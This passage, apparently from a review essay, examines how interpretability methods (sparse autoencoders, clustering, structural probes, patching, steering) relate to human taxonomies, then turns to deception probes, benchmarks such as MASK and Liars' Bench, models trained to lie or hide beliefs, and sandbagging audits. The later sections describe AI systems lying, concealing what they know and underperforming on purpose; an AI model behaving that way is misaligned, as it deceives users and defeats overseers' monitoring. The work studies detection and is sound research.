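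Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the features of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 entries. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The decomposition is only partial, as the second autoencoder accounted for 55% of the variation in the features, but many of the larger dictionary's features can clearly be split into parts.

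The features can also change when only the random initialization changes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared between runs. They recommend treating the learned features as a useful way to break down activations, without assuming that they are the features the model uses.

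*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial defence. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different starting point. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The model and dictionary size differ from Paulo and Belrose's, so the two percentages don't contradict each other.

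Removing the stable features damaged both the rebuilt activations and GPT-2's next-word predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable features often mentioned word fragments, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings.

The unstable features changed individually from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space, so even they weren't just noise. Two surveyors can map the same field with different axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and north-west. If a model's information about a topic is spread over such a region, the question of which axis is the model's own category may have no answer.

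Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, compared sparse features with a human scheme. They used an autoencoder with 131,072 features on layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, and text labeled with the 17 part-of-speech tags from Universal Dependencies (UD). For each tag, they trained a linear probe on the features and ranked the features by weight. They then counted how many of the top features they needed so that 95% of the words with that tag activated at least one of them.

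The tags were easy to recover, and a control with random tags suggested that the probes had learned more than individual words. Each tag depended on a fairly compact group of features rather than a single feature. The groups varied a lot in size, and the groups for related tags overlapped.

This looks like the derivation case, in which a probe builds the labeler's category from narrower ones. Feature splitting makes that hard to confirm, because a dictionary this large might divide nouns into many features even if the model has a general noun category. A smaller dictionary might contain a single noun feature. The study also used UD's tags to choose the groups, so it shows how the features relate to UD's taxonomy but not whether anyone would have found the same groups without UD.

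### Choices that remain with the researcher

The most obvious choice researchers must make with these methods is the number of groups. Dalvi and colleagues tried two standard ways of choosing it and found neither reliable. They settled on 1,000 to avoid both very large clusters and many clusters with fewer than five distinct words. Durrani and colleagues found that their patterns hold for 200 to 1,000 clusters, and Michael and colleagues got similar results with more than 32 classes. These checks support comparisons, such as the rise in matches after fine-tuning, but a single figure like 30% still depends on the settings. Leask and colleagues accept that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and advise researchers to try several sizes and choose one that suits the task.

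The clusters also depend on how distance is measured. In the earlier example, spinach, sweet potato, tomato and apple sit at the corners of a square. If sweetness changes the activations twice as much as seeds do, Dalvi and colleagues' algorithm will form one cluster of sweet foods and one of the rest. If seeds change them more, it will produce the botanist's division. It won't produce the cook's division in either case, since that requires separating the apple from the other three. A linear probe can reproduce all three groupings regardless of scale. Clustering favours distinctions that cause large differences in activations, which aren't necessarily the ones that later layers use.

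Different algorithms also assume that groups have different shapes. Yu and colleagues defend their method, which takes more computation than the popular k-means, on the grounds that k-means assumes clusters are round. Sparse autoencoders make assumptions of this kind too. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) trained small models on an artificial grammar and found that their activations clustered by part of speech. It then applied several autoencoder designs to those activations. In every design except SpaDE, some features tended to be active together across different parts of speech.

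People reintroduce human categories when they name the groups. Dalvi and colleagues asked three annotators to examine 279 clusters, and 243 (87%) were ultimately judged meaningful. Of the annotators' 174 labels, 152 concerned meaning, probably in part because their instructions were to consider meaning before grammar. To address concerns about subjectivity, the researchers report an agreement score of 0.61, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But that score compares each annotator with the final decision, which the annotators had helped to make, so it probably overstates how often they agreed independently.

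A convincing automatically generated name is weak evidence that a model has learned a category, unless the same procedure fails to find that category in an untrained model. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which autoencoders trained on language models with random weights still produced features with plausible descriptions.

All these methods can miss real structure. Dalvi and colleagues left function words out of their data, so their clusters can't help decide between UD and SUD, which differ mainly in how they treat those words. Like Durrani and colleagues, they clustered single words, and both groups acknowledge that models may also have categories for whole phrases. When Durrani and colleagues fine-tuned models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they found no clusters matching the labels, and they suspect that clustering single words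 was the reason. The models had learned those labels from training, but the labels depend on how two sentences relate, which a group of similar words can't easily capture.

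## Distinctions outside the training labels, and tests by intervention

A probe can give different scores to two examples with the same label. Suppose the vegetable probe, trained on the cook's labels, gives carrots 0.95 and tomatoes 0.75. Both are labeled vegetables, so the probe classifies both correctly, but the gap between their scores didn't come from the labels. It may be noise, or something in the activations may set tomatoes apart. If the gap recurs across many sentences and many models, noise is unlikely to explain it. Linguists have used this idea to look for grammatical distinctions that an annotation scheme leaves out.

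### One tree, two distances

*Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models* (Kennedy, 2025) compares sentences such as "They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him". Their dependency trees are identical, with "they" and "annoy" both attached to the main verb and therefore two links apart. Generative linguists give the two sentences different structures. On their analysis, "they" starts out as the subject of "annoy" in the first sentence and moves to the front. In the second, "annoy" has its own silent subject, and its clause has an extra layer. If a model's activations reflect that layer, a structural probe should place "they" and "annoy" further apart in the second sentence.

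Kennedy trained structural probes on ordinary dependency trees for eight models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and applied them to 33,120 such sentences. The average distance between "they" and "annoy" was 2.04 after verbs like "wanted" and 1.82 after verbs like "seemed". Between "annoy" and "him", where the theory predicts no difference, it was 1.50 after both kinds of verb. The results for "they" and "to" were weaker, and only two of the eight models showed a significant difference on their own.

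The training trees treat both kinds of sentence alike, so the probes were picking up something the trees don't mark. It could be the extra layer or a difference in meaning. The subject of "want to annoy" has a role in both the wanting and the annoying, while the subject of "seem to annoy" has a role only in the annoying. Kennedy accepts that this extra role could explain the result, and argues that syntax and meaning are too entangled to separate completely.

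*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* describes a probe trained to tell ordinary sentences from copies with words randomly inserted, deleted or shuffled, so no label marked an error of agreement or word form. The paper reports that the probe still beat sentence probability at separating acceptable from unacceptable sentences in three English benchmarks. It also worked in languages it hadn't been trained on. With Gemma-2-9B, its AUC on Swedish was 0.83, against 0.66 for probability. The probe did worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, so it wasn't simply detecting anything odd.

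### Three questions about eating

Chen and Chin applied Kennedy's approach to sets of three questions, such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" They call the embedded clauses bare, infinitival and finite. They trained structural probes on UD trees for 13 models and, in 1,000 of these sets, measured the distance from the embedded subject ("him" or "he") to its verb ("eat" or "ate") and from "what" to the embedded subject. They designed the questions so that the first pair of words would always be one link apart in UD and the second pair two links apart.

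The distance from subject to verb was shorter in finite clauses than in bare ones, and longer in infinitival clauses. This held in all 13 models, at a majority of layers in each. The typical change was between −0.10 and −0.29 for finite clauses and between +0.08 and +0.31 for infinitival ones. The distance from "what" to the subject was longer in finite clauses in every model, by 0.10 to 0.50. Distances in the bare clauses were around 2 to 3, so these are changes of roughly 5–20%. (The figures are medians over the layers where an effect was significant, which leaves out the layers with no clear effect.)

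Chen and Chin explain the pattern with phases, a concept from Chomsky's Minimalist Program. A phase is a chunk of sentence structure, and once it is complete, only its edge remains accessible. In this theory, "what" starts as the object of "eat" and moves to the front of the question. It crosses one phase boundary in the bare question, two in the infinitival and three in the finite, so it should be furthest from the subject in the finite one. A phase boundary also separates subject from verb in both the infinitival and the finite clause, which should increase the distance between them. But the finite clause is itself a phase that contains both words, and Chen and Chin propose that sharing a phase reduces that distance.

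That last step is their own addition, since phase theory is about which grammatical operations are possible, not distances between activations. The theory also doesn't determine the size of the push or the pull, so the prediction that finite clauses will have shorter distances depends on the pull being stronger. Chen and Chin call phases "one possible account" and put more weight on the change of sign itself.

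### Two signs, two possible causes

They argue mainly that no simpler explanation predicts both signs. In the infinitival question, "to" separates "him" from "eat", which could lengthen that distance, but "he" and "ate" are adjacent, as are "him" and "eat" in the bare question. An explanation based on the amount of structure also fails, because extra structure should only push words apart.

The two signs could have different causes, and the shorter distance in finite clauses may come from UD after all. Universal Dependencies' *xcomp* guidelines treat "them" as the object of "expect" in "We expect them to change their minds". By that rule, "him" and "eat" both attach to "expect" and are two links apart. GUCorpling, the guidelines for another English treebank, applies the same analysis to "let someone do something", and "let" is one of Chen and Chin's four verbs for bare clauses.

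The following table applies these rules to a set with "let".

| | let him eat | expect him to eat | think he ate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject to verb:** links in Chen and Chin's design | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links under UD's guidelines | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Words apart | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Measured distance | baseline | longer | shorter |
| **"What" to subject:** links in Chen and Chin's design | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Links under UD's guidelines | 3 | 3 | 2 |
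| Words apart | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Measured distance | baseline | longer in most models | longer |

The subject-verb distances can be explained without phases. UD predicts the shorter distance in the finite clause, and the extra "to" can account for the longer one in the infinitival clause. Word distance strongly affected the structural probes that Diego-Simón and colleagues tested, so an effect of "to" is quite plausible.

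Chen and Chin checked their design by running all 3,000 questions through spaCy, an automatic parser, and found the same subject–verb distance across the set for 98.8% of items. But spaCy uses an older style of annotation. They say this style agrees with UD on the links that matter here, but UD's published rule for "expect" contradicts that. Their probes learned from a treebank that follows the UD analysis in many sentences. In the GitHub discussion *iobj/obj (with ccomp and xcomp) consistency in matrix verb annotations*, tzshi (2018) counted 903 cases in which a verb has both an object and a clause of this kind, and another participant noted that several involved "make", "let" or "keep".

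Chen and Chin also ran a control with "expect" as the main verb in both questions, "What did she expect he ate?" and "What did she expect him to eat?" The infinitival distance was longer in all 13 models, by 0.19 to 0.39, so the result didn't come only from a difference in meaning between "think" and "expect". But "expect" can't take a bare clause, so the control can't test both signs with one verb. Compared with bare clauses containing other verbs, the finite distance was slightly *longer* in four of the 13 models. Infinitival distances still exceeded finite ones in every model, but both UD's rule and the extra "to" predict that.

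The distance from "what" to the subject is better evidence for a distinction outside the labels. By UD's guidelines, it should be shortest in the finite question, but all 13 models showed the opposite. The number of intervening words can't explain this, because it is the same in all three questions. But the pronoun changes from "him" to "he", and "what" and "him" may be closer partly because both look like objects. Three of the seven embedded subjects, such as "the student", have the same form in all three questions, so measuring them separately would be a simple test of this explanation.

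A probe can therefore carry information that its labels don't contain, but identifying that information requires another theory. If that theory is Minimalism, a second human taxonomy replaces the first. The probe may be responding to the phases that Minimalism posits, or to which verbs usually introduce which kinds of clause.

### Replacing the verb's activation

Comparing finished sentences can't remove all the differences between them, so Chen and Chin used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. They ran a model on "What did she expect him to eat?" and, at an early layer, replaced the activation for "expect" with that for a verb like "think" from a matching finite question. The later layers then ran as usual. The measured words, including "him" and "to", stayed the same, so differences in case, tense or word distance couldn't explain any change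 in the measurements.

If the probes track phases, this patch should lengthen the distance from "what" to "him" and shorten the distance from "him" to "eat". The reverse patch, from an infinitival question into a finite one, should do the opposite. In 8 of the 13 models, all four changes had the predicted sign. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, the first patch raised one distance by 0.31 and lowered the other by 0.40. In three more models, only one patch had the predicted effects. In the remaining two, both patches changed the distance from "what" to the subject in the wrong direction.

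Swapping a verb for another of the same class usually changed the distances by less than 0.1, so the disturbance from patching alone is unlikely to explain the main effects. The sizes of those effects may be somewhat overstated, because Chen and Chin looked around the layer where each original difference was strongest and reported the largest significant change.

The patch still doesn't show why the distances changed. It worked best at the first layer, where an activation probably contains little beyond the word itself, so patching there is much like changing the word. A model that has learned how "think" is used will predict a subject such as "he" after it. The model may then represent "him" more like the subject of "eat", which would shorten that distance under UD's rules too. UD's rules account less well for the distance from "what" to "him". They predict that it should also shrink, but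 it moved as phase theory predicts in both directions in 11 of the 13 models.

Chen and Chin found that a patch at the main verb changed how later layers represented the other words. They measured nothing else, and they explicitly leave open whether the model's behaviour depends on this structure. Looking at the output after the same patch wouldn't settle the question, because changing "expect" to "think" would probably change the next-word predictions whether or not the model uses phases. A more precise test would change only the part of an activation that the probe reads, then check whether the model's preference between two continuations shifts.

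### Erasing and steering

Researchers have two common ways to make such a targeted change. If u is a direction of length 1 in activation space, they can erase it or steer along it:

erasing: h′ = h − (u · h)u

steering: h′ = h + αu.

Erasing removes the component of the activation h along the direction u, so a probe using u gives every example the same score. Steering adds a fixed amount, α, in that direction. If the direction represents "vegetable", steering might make a model more likely to continue a recipe as if an ingredient were a vegetable.

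Erasing one direction is rarely enough to remove a property, because another probe can often find it elsewhere in the activation. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which搭 trains a linear probe, erases its direction, and repeats this on what remains until no linear probe does better than guessing. They then compare the model's word predictions before and after the erasure. They also remove the same number of random directions, to check that any damage doesn't come simply from losing part of the activation. They found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model's predictions depended on the property.

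A change in behaviour after erasure is better evidence than probe accuracy, but erasing a derived category can also change behaviour. In the earlier model with one entry for sweetness and one for seeds, the natural direction for the cook's probe runs diagonally from spinach, at (0, 0), to the apple, at (1, 1). Erasing this direction moves both foods to (0, 0). Later layers that use sweetness then receive the same input for an apple as for spinach, and the output changes. A researcher might conclude that the model had been using the category "vegetable", when it had been using sweetness.

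If erasing a property changes nothing, the result is also ambiguous. The model may not use the property, or it may have a copy in a form that linear probes can't find. Steering with a large enough α produces activations that the model would never produce by itself, and its response to them may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

### Probe scores and grammatical performance

If models used the trees that structural probes recover, we might expect models with more accurate trees to make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained two versions of the structural probe, plus a probe that predicts each word's head, all on UD trees. They measured grammatical performance with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has an acceptable sentence and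 an almost identical one with an error, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

None of the three probes significantly predicted which models did better on the whole benchmark. For the head-finding probe, the fitted line was flat. The result for the standard structural probe is less conclusive. It implies a correlation of about 0.28, but with only 32 models a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant, so a modest relationship could have gone undetected.

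Among the 13 types of grammatical phenomenon, only agreement between words like "himself" and the nouns they refer to showed a significant correlation, and only for the two structural probes. Agarwal and colleagues are wary even of this result, because a control probe they trained to recover word similarities from context-free word vectors predicted how well models handled irregular verb forms. If a probe with no information about sentence structure can predict performance on one grammatical task, a single correlation for a syntax probe is weak evidence.

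They then used four especially hard sets of pairs to check, for each sentence, whether the probe found the link that seemed most relevant, such as the one between subject and verb, and whether the model preferred the acceptable sentence. In three of the four sets, the two results agreed only 40–60% of the time for most models, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The probe's trees also weren't reliably better for pairs that a model got right. They were significantly better in at least five models for only eight of the 67 sets.

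This is strong evidence against using an attachment score to measure how well a model handles grammar, but weaker evidence about what the models use. The models might rely on links that UD doesn't draw, or on UD-like links that these probes detect poorly. They might also need only a small part of the tree, such as whether the subject is plural. Agarwal and colleagues ran no interventions, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. They describe a 2021 experiment by Mycal Tucker and colleagues, who edited activations to remove information that a syntax probe had found. The edits sometimes changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways, but the effects weren't consistent across models or probes.

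### Two directions at 30 degrees

Even an intervention that changes behaviour as expected may fit more than one taxonomy. Suppose researchers train one probe on the cook's labels for "vegetable" and another on the botanist's, and the probes find directions 30 degrees apart. That is a large overlap, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

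Steering by α along u raises the cook's score by α and the botanist's score by α(u · v) = α cos 30°, or about 0.87α. If the model then writes about the food as a vegetable, this doesn't establish that the cook's probe, rather than the botanist's, found the category that matters, because both scores rose. Steering by α along v would likewise raise the botanist's score by α and the cook's by about 0.87α. Erasing u also removes most of the botanist's score. If an activation lies entirely along v and has a botanist's score of 1, erasing u cuts that score to 1 − cos² 30°, or 0.25.

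To separate the two, the researchers need to change one score while holding the other fixed. They can take the part of v at right angles to u and scale it to length 1, which gives a direction w. Steering by α along w leaves the cook's score unchanged and raises the botanist's by 0.5α. The table shows how much the model's own response would change per unit of steering if later layers read a single direction.

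| Direction the later layers read | Steering along u | Steering along w |
|---|---|---|
| The cook's, u | 1.00 | 0 |
| The botanist's, v | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Halfway between them | 0.97 | 0.26 |

Steering along u barely distinguishes the three cases, while steering along w separates them clearly. The same approach could compare UD with SUD by changing the distances one probe measures while keeping the other's fixed. Real results would be less clear, since later layers may combine many directions nonlinearly and a probe's direction shifts somewhat with its training data. The researchers also have to think of the botanist before they can run the test, and steering along u alone would give them no reason to look for her. A response of 0.97 and 0.26 would mean that the model's category belonged to neither scheme.

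## Deception probes when the definition of deception changes

Anyone who labels a model's answers for a deception probe needs a definition of deception, and under most definitions also has to judge what the model believed. The sentence "this car has never crashed" can be a lie from a dealer who knows about a crash and an honest mistake from one who doesn't. By contrast, a linguist can annotate the syntax of "She sat on the chair" under UD or SUD without knowing who wrote it.

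### Lying, misleading and being wrong

Suppose a buyer asks a chatbot whether a used car has ever crashed. In this table, a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, and an attempt to deceive is anything said in order to give the buyer a false belief.

| The chatbot's belief and answer | False statement | Lie | Attempt to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knows the car crashed and says "no" to make a sale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
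| It wrongly believes the car never crashed and says "no" | Yes | No | No |
| It knows the car crashed and says, truthfully, "It passed its inspection last month" to make a sale | No | No | Yes |
| It wrongly believes the car crashed and says "no" to make a sale | No | Yes | Yes |
| It knows the car crashed and says "no" as a dishonest dealer in a story the buyer requested | Yes | Disputed | No |

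Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, argue that many tests of honesty really measure whether a model has its facts right. They define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the listener accept it. This would exclude the dealer in the story. MASK has 1,500 examples that pressure a model to say something false. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The benchmark covers only false statements, not omissions. Its designers wrote scenarios in which a false answer would plausibly mislead someone, but they don't check each answer for intent.

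Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement of intent. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), it defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, and the model's belief as whatever it consistently asserts when under no pressure to lie. The benchmark has 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models. It sorts the lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the belief is about, according to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026).

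Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, are interested in strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Such deception doesn't require a false statement. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, illustrates this with an American court case. An examiner asked Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but it hid that he'd had personal accounts too.

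Other researchers avoid claims about the model's mind. *AgentDecept* (2026) labels an AI agent's report as deceptive if it materially misleads the user about the task, judged against a record of what the agent did. If an agent claims to have imported ten files but imported eight, annotators label one falsification and don't add a second label for concealing the two missing files. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) defined deception by its effect on people in one of its datasets. A conversation with a dishonest agent counted as deceptive if the participant abandoned a correct answer or became more than 20 percent less confident in it, so a lie that nobody believed didn't count. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), by contrast, requires both a deceptive intention and deceptive behaviour.

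### Judging what a model believes

In one Liars' Bench dataset, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Al Zami and colleagues counted 190 responses from Llama-3.3-70B that consist only of the sentence "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 are lies and 112 are honest. Because the wording is identical, the label has to come from evidence of whether the model knew the answer, such as its replies to the same question in other settings.

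The definition of deception affects which probes work. Al Zami and colleagues built directions by contrasting a model's activations when it played deceptive and honest characters. When Llama's lies and honest denials were worded identically, these directions separated them no better than random directions often do. Another direction, built by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, separated such lies from honest denials on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third. A probe for a deceptive manner and a probe for hidden knowledge can therefore give different results on the same lies.

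MASK establishes what a model believes by asking it each question three times without pressure, plus two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. If the answers are inconsistent, MASK records that the model has no belief. A language model does the labelling, and its final verdicts matched those from human labels on 86.4% of 150 examples.

Smith and colleagues object that a belief a model expresses under a neutral prompt may change under a different prompt. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked after MASK prompts, but not after this one. They conclude that the prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was sincere, although a labeler who relied on Gemini's usual answer would have called it a lie.

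Intent is even harder to establish. An opossum plays dead by reflex, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably closer to the opossum. Smith and colleagues suggest testing for intent by changing what the audience appears to know and checking whether the behaviour adapts. We can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we have a fair idea of what it wants. We are unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals, and in a plain conversation its only actions are further statements.

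Some answers that look deceptive are not attempts to deceive. In an early version of a Liars' Bench dataset, the prompts contained a multiple-choice question about viruses, a statement that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then said it had done so deliberately. Its answer seemed to contradict its own beliefs, but it probably wasn't trying to deceive the user, since it disclosed that the answer was deliberately wrong.

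Liars' Bench avoids the problem of intent by targeting statements the model knows are false, but its labels still depend on what the model believes. Smith and colleagues argue that a detector of known falsehoods would also catch strategic deception. Berger replies that it would miss people like Bronston, who mislead with true statements. I think Berger is right about single answers, but the detector would miss less if an investigator could ask follow-up questions, since a direct one would have forced Bronston to lie, confess or visibly dodge.

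The labels can also be wrong, because an error in the answer key can cause a model's correct answer to be labelled a lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) checked another Liars' Bench dataset, which treats a wrong answer under pressure as a lie if the model answered correctly under neutral prompts. Their automated checker disputed the official answer for 34% of the Llama-3.3-70B examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest.

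They respond to the problem by building models whose beliefs are easier to verify. They require a model to know it is lying in the same conversation where it lies, while Liars' Bench accepts a contrary belief that the model holds in some other context. They surveyed seven families of models trained to lie or hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they denied. They then trained 13 new models from two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before answering.

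One of these models treats the user as female but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked, it reasons that it knows the gender but should deny it, then does so. Because training had included such reasoning, Cooney and colleagues also looked for the belief in unfamiliar tasks. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, the model used the feminine "allée". Across the male and female versions, the models based on Qwen 3.6 acted on the trained gender in 78% of such tests and those based on Qwen 3.5 in 60%. This behaviour is much better evidence of a belief than a trained denial is. But the method works only for beliefs that show up somewhere in the model's reasoning or behaviour, so it can't provide examples of a lie that leaves no such trace.

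### A probe trained on instructions

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced the most widely used deception probe in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One system prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and another tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers insert the same factual statement as the model's reply under both prompts. They discard the last five tokens, so a training example might end at "The blue whale is the", before the sentence becomes true or false. A logistic regression learns to predict, from the activations on the remaining tokens, which prompt the model received. To score a new response, the probe averages its scores over the response's tokens.

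The labels come from the two prompts, one instructing the model to be honest and the other to be deceptive. The probe's training data contains no lies, only unfinished sentences placed after one of these instructions. Even so, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on much richer scenarios, including one in which a model hides insider trading from its boss. They also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold differently from the method described. After they corrected it, the share of deceptive responses caught in the role-playing scenario fell from 96% to 73.2%.

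Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for how often "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with "the model lied" when a model writes its own answers. If both instructions are equally common and lying is always an option, the rate is

agreement = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive],

where d is the share of answers that are lies under each instruction. A model that lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 80% of the time when told to deceive gives ½ (0.95 + 0.80), or 87.5%. In one control, Jayabahu inserted replies that contained no answer to the question and so could not be lies. Probes could still tell which instruction the model had received. A high AUC on an instruction pair is therefore not evidence of lie detection by itself.

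The instruction-pair probe did poorly on the models with verified beliefs. Its median balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of lies and honest answers classified correctly) was 0.85 on ordinary prompted lies but 0.52, barely above chance, on the trained liars. AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still ranked many lies above honest answers, but its threshold no longer separated the two well. Balanced accuracy was also about 0.5 when Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary Qwen model to deny knowing the user's gender, so training was not the only cause. The probe seems to detect false denials of knowledge poorly, whether they come from a prompt or from training.

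Another probe reads the model's activation while the model answers the question "did you lie?" It scored 0.81 on ordinary prompted lies and 0.65 on the trained liars. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained liars, but it had an advantage because the dataset included only examples whose reasoning revealed the belief.

Cooney and colleagues also asked whether the model had been "honest" or its answer "truthful". The median balanced accuracy across models was 0.82 for "lie" and 0.79 for each of the others. The differences were larger within individual models. With DeepSeek-V3.2, "lie" scored 0.87 and "honest" 0.73, while with Gemma 2 9B, "truthful" did best. The wording evidently affects accuracy, but no wording was best for every model.

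A probe can still be useful if it detects something that only correlates with lying. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team secretly trained models to underperform on tests and another tried to identify them. An instruction-pair probe gave one of these models, Cedar, raised deception scores across many tests. But when Cedar played noughts and crosses, the probe tended to score its correct moves as more deceptive than its deliberate blunders. The probe did not help with another model, Oak. It seems to have responded more to something general about Cedar than to each act of deception, so its scores were enough to raise suspicion but not to show what Cedar believed at any moment.

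### Why the prompt pair matters so much

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 instruction-pair probes on Gemma 2 9B. They varied the prompt pair, the set of factual statements, the layer and the tokens used, and then calculated how much of the variation in AUC went with each choice. For one factor, such as the prompt pair, the share is

share = Σ n_g (m_g − m)² / Σ (AUC_i − m)².

Here m is the average AUC of all probes, m_g is the average for the n_g probes that use option g, and the lower sum covers every probe. The prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance, the layer for 2.7%, the factual statements for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the prompt pair accounted for 71.0%.

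Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes detect an intent to deceive, because changing the subject of the statements makes little difference. But both classes contain the same statements, so changing their subject doesn't change what the labels mean, whereas changing the prompt pair does. The prompt pair is in effect the annotation scheme, and the 70.6% shows how strongly a probe's performance depends on it. This would be true whether the probes detected intentions or only the effects of different instructions.

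The size of the share also depends on which options the researchers tried. Consider these invented AUCs for three prompt pairs at two layers.

| | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Pair B | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Pair C | 0.86 | 0.76 |

In an experiment with only A and B, the prompt pair accounts for 94% of the variance and the layer for 6%. With only A and C, the prompt pair accounts for 14% and the layer for 86%. Changing the layer makes the same difference of 0.10 in both experiments.

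Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 prompt pairs and tried three layers (20, 25 and 31). The pairs also cover a wider range than the layers, from blunt lies to white lies, and seven are controls for behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking. This difference in range matters more than the difference in number, because 57 pairs that had no effect would account for only about 3% of the variance among 2,000 probes by chance. Layer choice might have had a much larger effect if the layers had covered a wider range. On the Liars' Bench dataset of denied knowledge, Al Zami and colleagues report an AUC of 0.12 for an instruction-pair probe at layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B, whereas a probe trained the same way at the middle layer ranked the lies well.

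### Sixteen types of deception

Natarajan and colleagues took 16 types of deception from a 1991 book edited by Daniel Druckman and Robert Bjork, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write one prompt pair for each. The deceptive prompt for "partial truth" is an instruction to leave out important details, and the one for "overt lie" is an instruction to state the opposite of the facts.

The researchers tested the probes on ten datasets, including five from MASK. The standard honest-or-deceptive probe had a mean AUC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721. When they picked the best of the type-specific probes for each dataset after seeing the results, the mean rose to 0.797. They conclude that deception comes in distinct kinds and that organisations should choose probes to suit the threats they face.

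Choosing the best probe after seeing the test scores inflates its score. Suppose all 16 probes have a true AUC of 0.70 on some dataset, and chance moves each measured score by about 0.04, which is realistic for 200 examples. If those errors are independent, the best measured score will average about 0.77. The real inflation is probably smaller, because probes tested on the same examples tend to make similar errors.

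Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half to check whether the best probe stayed the same. The best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real. They report the ranks but not the best probes' average AUC on the second halves, which would be a fairer figure than 0.797.

The largest gain was on MASK's questions about known facts, where the standard probe had an AUC of 0.374 and a probe for dishonesty under pressure had 0.697. The standard probe did worse than chance, and reversing its scores would give 0.626, so much of the gain comes from no longer ranking honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. The standard probe may have made this mistake because it was responding to the model's departure from its role. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully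 answered an awkward question about the 737 MAX, and the probe flagged the answer.

Natarajan and colleagues correlated the probes' scores across all the test examples and found four groups. If the 16 types were distinct kinds of intent in the model, we might expect 16 distinguishable patterns of scores.

| Types whose probes give similar scores | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.85 |
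| Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, dishonesty under pressure | 0.53 |
| Backstabbing, hoax, pretense | 0.59 |
| Counterfeit | – |

The groups in the scores are broader than the categories in the human taxonomy, and they don't follow the usual definitions. Overt lies and partial truths fall in the same group, although someone can tell a partial truth without saying anything false. The forgery and counterfeit prompts both tell the model to make up evidence, but they fall in different groups.

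The researchers then generated a test dataset for each type. The matching probe ranked among the top three for its own type in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about three expected by chance. The matching probe also beat the standard probe in 12 cases. So there is some match between a probe's type and what it detects. But many of the probes did well on several datasets, including those for evasion, hoaxes and forgery. Natarajan and colleagues accept that part of what the probes share is a general signal of deceptive intent.

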